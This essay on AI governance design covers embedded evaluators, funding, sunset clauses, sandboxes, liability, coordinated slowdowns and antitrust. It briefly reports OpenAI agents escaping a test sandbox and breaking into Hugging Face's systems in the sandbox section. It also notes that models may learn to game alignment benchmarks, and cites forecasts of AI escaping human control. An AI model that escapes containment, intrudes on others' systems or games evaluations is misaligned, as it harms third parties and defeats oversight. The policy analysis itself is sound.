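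Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun working with access like an employee's. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes similar limits, and says OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication.

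METR's study of Anthropic's research speed shows how much these limits can matter. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information, though Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for anyone who fears a race, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. As a result, readers could not check METR's conclusions for themselves.

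Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. METR later disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which is evidence that it can contradict the company in public. His point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic grants METR's access and can withdraw it. A bank has no such power over its supervisor, and only a law could give AI evaluators the same security.

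Evaluators also need standards to evaluate against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If she is right, publishing evidence matters more than certifying compliance, because other researchers need the evidence to develop standards and redactions slow that work.

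Funding is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system for funding them exists. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. Funding evaluators through a levy on all frontier companies, with a public body choosing who evaluates whom, would make their income less dependent on one company's goodwill.

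### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis proposes instead using industry money to fund a standards body that would write testing methods and run tests in areas that matter to national security. The money would pay for large amounts of computing power and for specialists whom governments struggle to hire. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund through fees. FINRA writes rules for them and can fine or expel them.

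This design guards against rules from officials who don't understand the technology. It can fail through regulatory capture, and FINRA's history is a warning. The fraudster Bernard Madoff had served on the board of its predecessor, and in 2009 FINRA's own review found that its examiners had missed chances to look into his firm. FINRA is more than an industry club because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. An AI standards body would need a comparable overseer with enough technical staff to disagree with it. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it would need more technical staff to fill that role.

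### Laws with an end date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This keeps a bad rule from staying in force just because nobody repeals it, one of the dangers in the evidence dilemma. Legislators may also agree to try a rule that they would reject if it were permanent. In 2007 the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit new problems because legislators will know more when they vote again.

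The usual objection to temporary laws is that each renewal brings more lobbying. Rebecca Kysar, another legal scholar, argued in 2011 that these laws give interest groups reasons to keep paying for influence and politicians reasons to keep asking for money. Congress renewed the research tax credit more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, and companies had to defend it each time.

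For AI, the worse problem may be that lobbying decides which rules survive a sunset clause. Suppose a pause would cost five companies billions while giving each member of the public only a little protection. When the pause comes up for renewal, those companies only have to block one bill to end it. Now suppose a licensing rule earns the same companies billions by keeping newcomers out. Mancur Olson's account of lobbying predicts that they will defend the rule and that hardly anyone who pays slightly higher prices will oppose them. The pause would then expire and the licensing rule would be renewed, whatever their merits.

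Permanent laws attract lobbyists too, as Colorado's experience shows, but a law with a sunset clause expires if legislators fail to agree on renewing it. A law protecting American companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed in the autumn of 2025 despite support in both parties, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily. Congress has been deadlocked on AI, so a federal AI law with a sunset clause could well lapse too.

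Legislators can decide whether a rule expires or continues by default according to which mistake would be harder to undo. They could let a costly rule against an uncertain danger expire unless they renew it, and keep a duty to report incidents in force unless they repeal it, with a scheduled review. In Texas, permanent staff review agencies that have sunset dates and report before the legislature votes, and the state has abolished or merged dozens of agencies this way. Such reviews achieve little without good data on a rule's effects.

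### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules while a company tests a product under supervision, usually for a limited time and with a limited number of customers. This reduces the risk of blocking a useful product just because lawmakers did not foresee it, and it lets officials watch the product in use before they write rules for it.

Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable companies outside it. That shows investors liked the sandbox, but not whether customers were better off. Utah's AI sandbox is more relevant here. The state's AI office studied mental-health chatbots and worked with a company developing one for teenagers, and the state drew on the office's work in a 2025 law on such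 chatbots.

A sandbox trial can become an exemption from the rules if companies can keep renewing it. A 2025 bill by Senator Ted Cruz would have let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total.

Sandboxes also work only if any harm stays inside the trial. This is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot with a few hundred users, but OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sandboxes are therefore better suited to new uses of AI than to the most capable new models.

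### Liability

If a company must pay for the harm it causes, officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work. The company usually knows more about this than officials do, and liability gives it a reason to find out what it doesn't know. Liability also guards against badly chosen rules, and it costs little if the feared harm never happens.

People who oppose a slowdown or new AI laws often rely on liability, as Zuckerberg does. David Sacks told a conference in September that existing law already holds companies responsible for harmful tools, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned at the same event against concluding that nobody is responsible because "it was an agent that did the bad thing".

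Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that halves the risk would save the world $2.5 billion on average but save the company only $250 million, so a company that looked only at its own losses would not take it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk while they were still able to. However, courts would have to estimate that risk, and experts disagree about it.

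Too much liability can also harm people by discouraging companies from making products they need. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove most American manufacturers out of the market, and Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without a trial. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that a wave of lawsuits against suppliers of materials for medical implants sharply reduced innovation in implants. If AI developers were liable for everything their customers did with a model, they might withdraw it from hospitals first, because mistakes there are expensive.

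### Preparing to slow down

The "Pacing the Frontier" signers wanted governments to develop the means of slowing AI before deciding whether to use them. This requires ways to check what large data centres are doing, legal powers that a court would uphold, and agreed measures of how close AI is to automating its own development. Huamani reports that OpenAI included such measures in its proposals for a federal law. In the earlier invented example, building this capacity did more good than harm under most assumptions because it does little harm if the danger turns out not to be real.

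In a precedent from arms control, scientists from the American and Soviet sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests, before their governments had agreed to ban any. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, where tests were harder to detect and the two sides could not agree how to inspect them. The technical work showed negotiators which promises they could check, though it did not produce the political agreement.

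Preparation may never lead to action. Companies might also take more risks because they believe AI development could be slowed if necessary, and a government could use its new powers against a company it disliked. Specifying in writing what would trigger action would reduce the risks of inaction and abuse of power, though the dispute over Anthropic's research speed shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. Preparations also won't help if the danger arrives before they are complete.

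### When competitors agree to slow down

A company can legally slow its own work. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Legal problems arise when competitors agree to slow down together.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is an agreement between rivals to produce less, which raises prices and leaves customers with worse products, whatever the companies say about their motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. There is reason to distrust such arguments. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt.

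On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

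The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. Companies that say similar things have not necessarily agreed to anything, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. A private deal on how much computing power to use next year would be much easier to challenge in court, so it is legally risky for companies to arrange a slowdown themselves.

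Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). An exemption wide enough to cover a slowdown might also cover price-fixing. Guidance is narrower and can reassure companies that sharing test results is safe. But it describes only what the government intends to do, and customers can still sue for triple damages, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

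A government that wants a coordinated slowdown can avoid most of the antitrust problem by ordering one, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other. It could also let companies make an agreement and supervise it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives antitrust protection to certain voluntary agreements that officials sponsor and monitor, and the US government used it during the Covid pandemic. Either way, officials rather than competitors have the final say over the pace, and they are responsible if they get it wrong.

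### What opposed camps both support

In April 2025 two groups published very different forecasts. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own research and escaping human control within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, predicts that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and argues that estimating the probability of extinction is of little use. That November, authors from both sides published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI progress inside one company would be bad. They supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to get better at tracking the industry.

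The pattern is similar in Washington. White reports that policymakers and developers who disagreed about regulation in September 2026 agreed that the discussion should focus on transparency and safety. A House committee was looking closely at third-party testing in a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In the Senate, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that could require government approval before companies launch certain models. Policymakers were far from agreeing on a pause. Representative Greg Casar wanted one for the most advanced models, while Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee, called it "extremely naive" to expect China to follow American limits.

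Such agreement may mean that a measure works under either view of the future, but it may also mean that the measure requires nothing difficult of anyone, or is worded so vaguely that each side can read its own policy into it. "Transparency" could mean publishing a web page of principles or giving an inspector access to training data. An official can check a measure by asking what an unwilling company would have to do differently. By that test, a promise to publish a safety framework is weak, since many companies had already made one voluntarily, and a legal duty to admit outside testers is considerably stronger.

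Evidence rules should also be judged by whether the evidence they produce could change a decision. The two groups of forecasters presumably each expect more information to prove them right, and at least one will be disappointed. If that group would then accept a different policy, the rules are worth much more than their modest cost. It might not, since the worried and sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment expected even good evidence to bring their views only slightly closer together.

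The measures that both camps support protect better against overregulating AI than against underregulating it. If AI turns out to be benign, they will have done little harm. If it is about to become uncontrollable, audits and incident reports will give warning but won't stop it, and someone will still have to decide whether to slow AI down, which the camps disagree about.

### Scoring the proposals

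Officials face hundreds of bills that mix these designs, and some have begun asking chatbots to compare them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, by a team led by Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School, presents a more systematic method. It scores a policy from 0 to 100 on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and economic strength. The team wrote descriptions of 31 kinds of provision, such as incident reporting or export controls. Software splits each policy into 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to each description, and keeps the best match. The team built the method on 91 model policies and interviews with 24 experts, then tried it on 883 more documents.

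Most policies served several goals. About 80% of the 91 scored highest on the goal the team had chosen them for, but often only narrowly. The EU's AI Act, for example, scored 61 on safety and 53 on national security. The 20 policies chosen as examples of safety rules scored slightly higher on average on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3), partly because both lists include cybersecurity.

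Commercial chatbots' scores showed much less overlap. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored competition at 100 and economic strength near zero, while the instrument scored them at 50 and 39. Neither set of scores is known to be correct. Chatbots may miss secondary provisions, and the instrument's similarity measure may compress its scores towards the middle, as the paper acknowledges.

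The scores measure what a policy is about, not whether it works. The software does not distinguish between passages that require something, forbid it or grant an exemption, so a bill that exempted every AI company from reporting incidents could score well on incident reporting. The Colorado AI Act, which never took effect, had the broadest coverage of any document within its own category, civil and human rights, with scores above 67 on three of the five kinds of provision.
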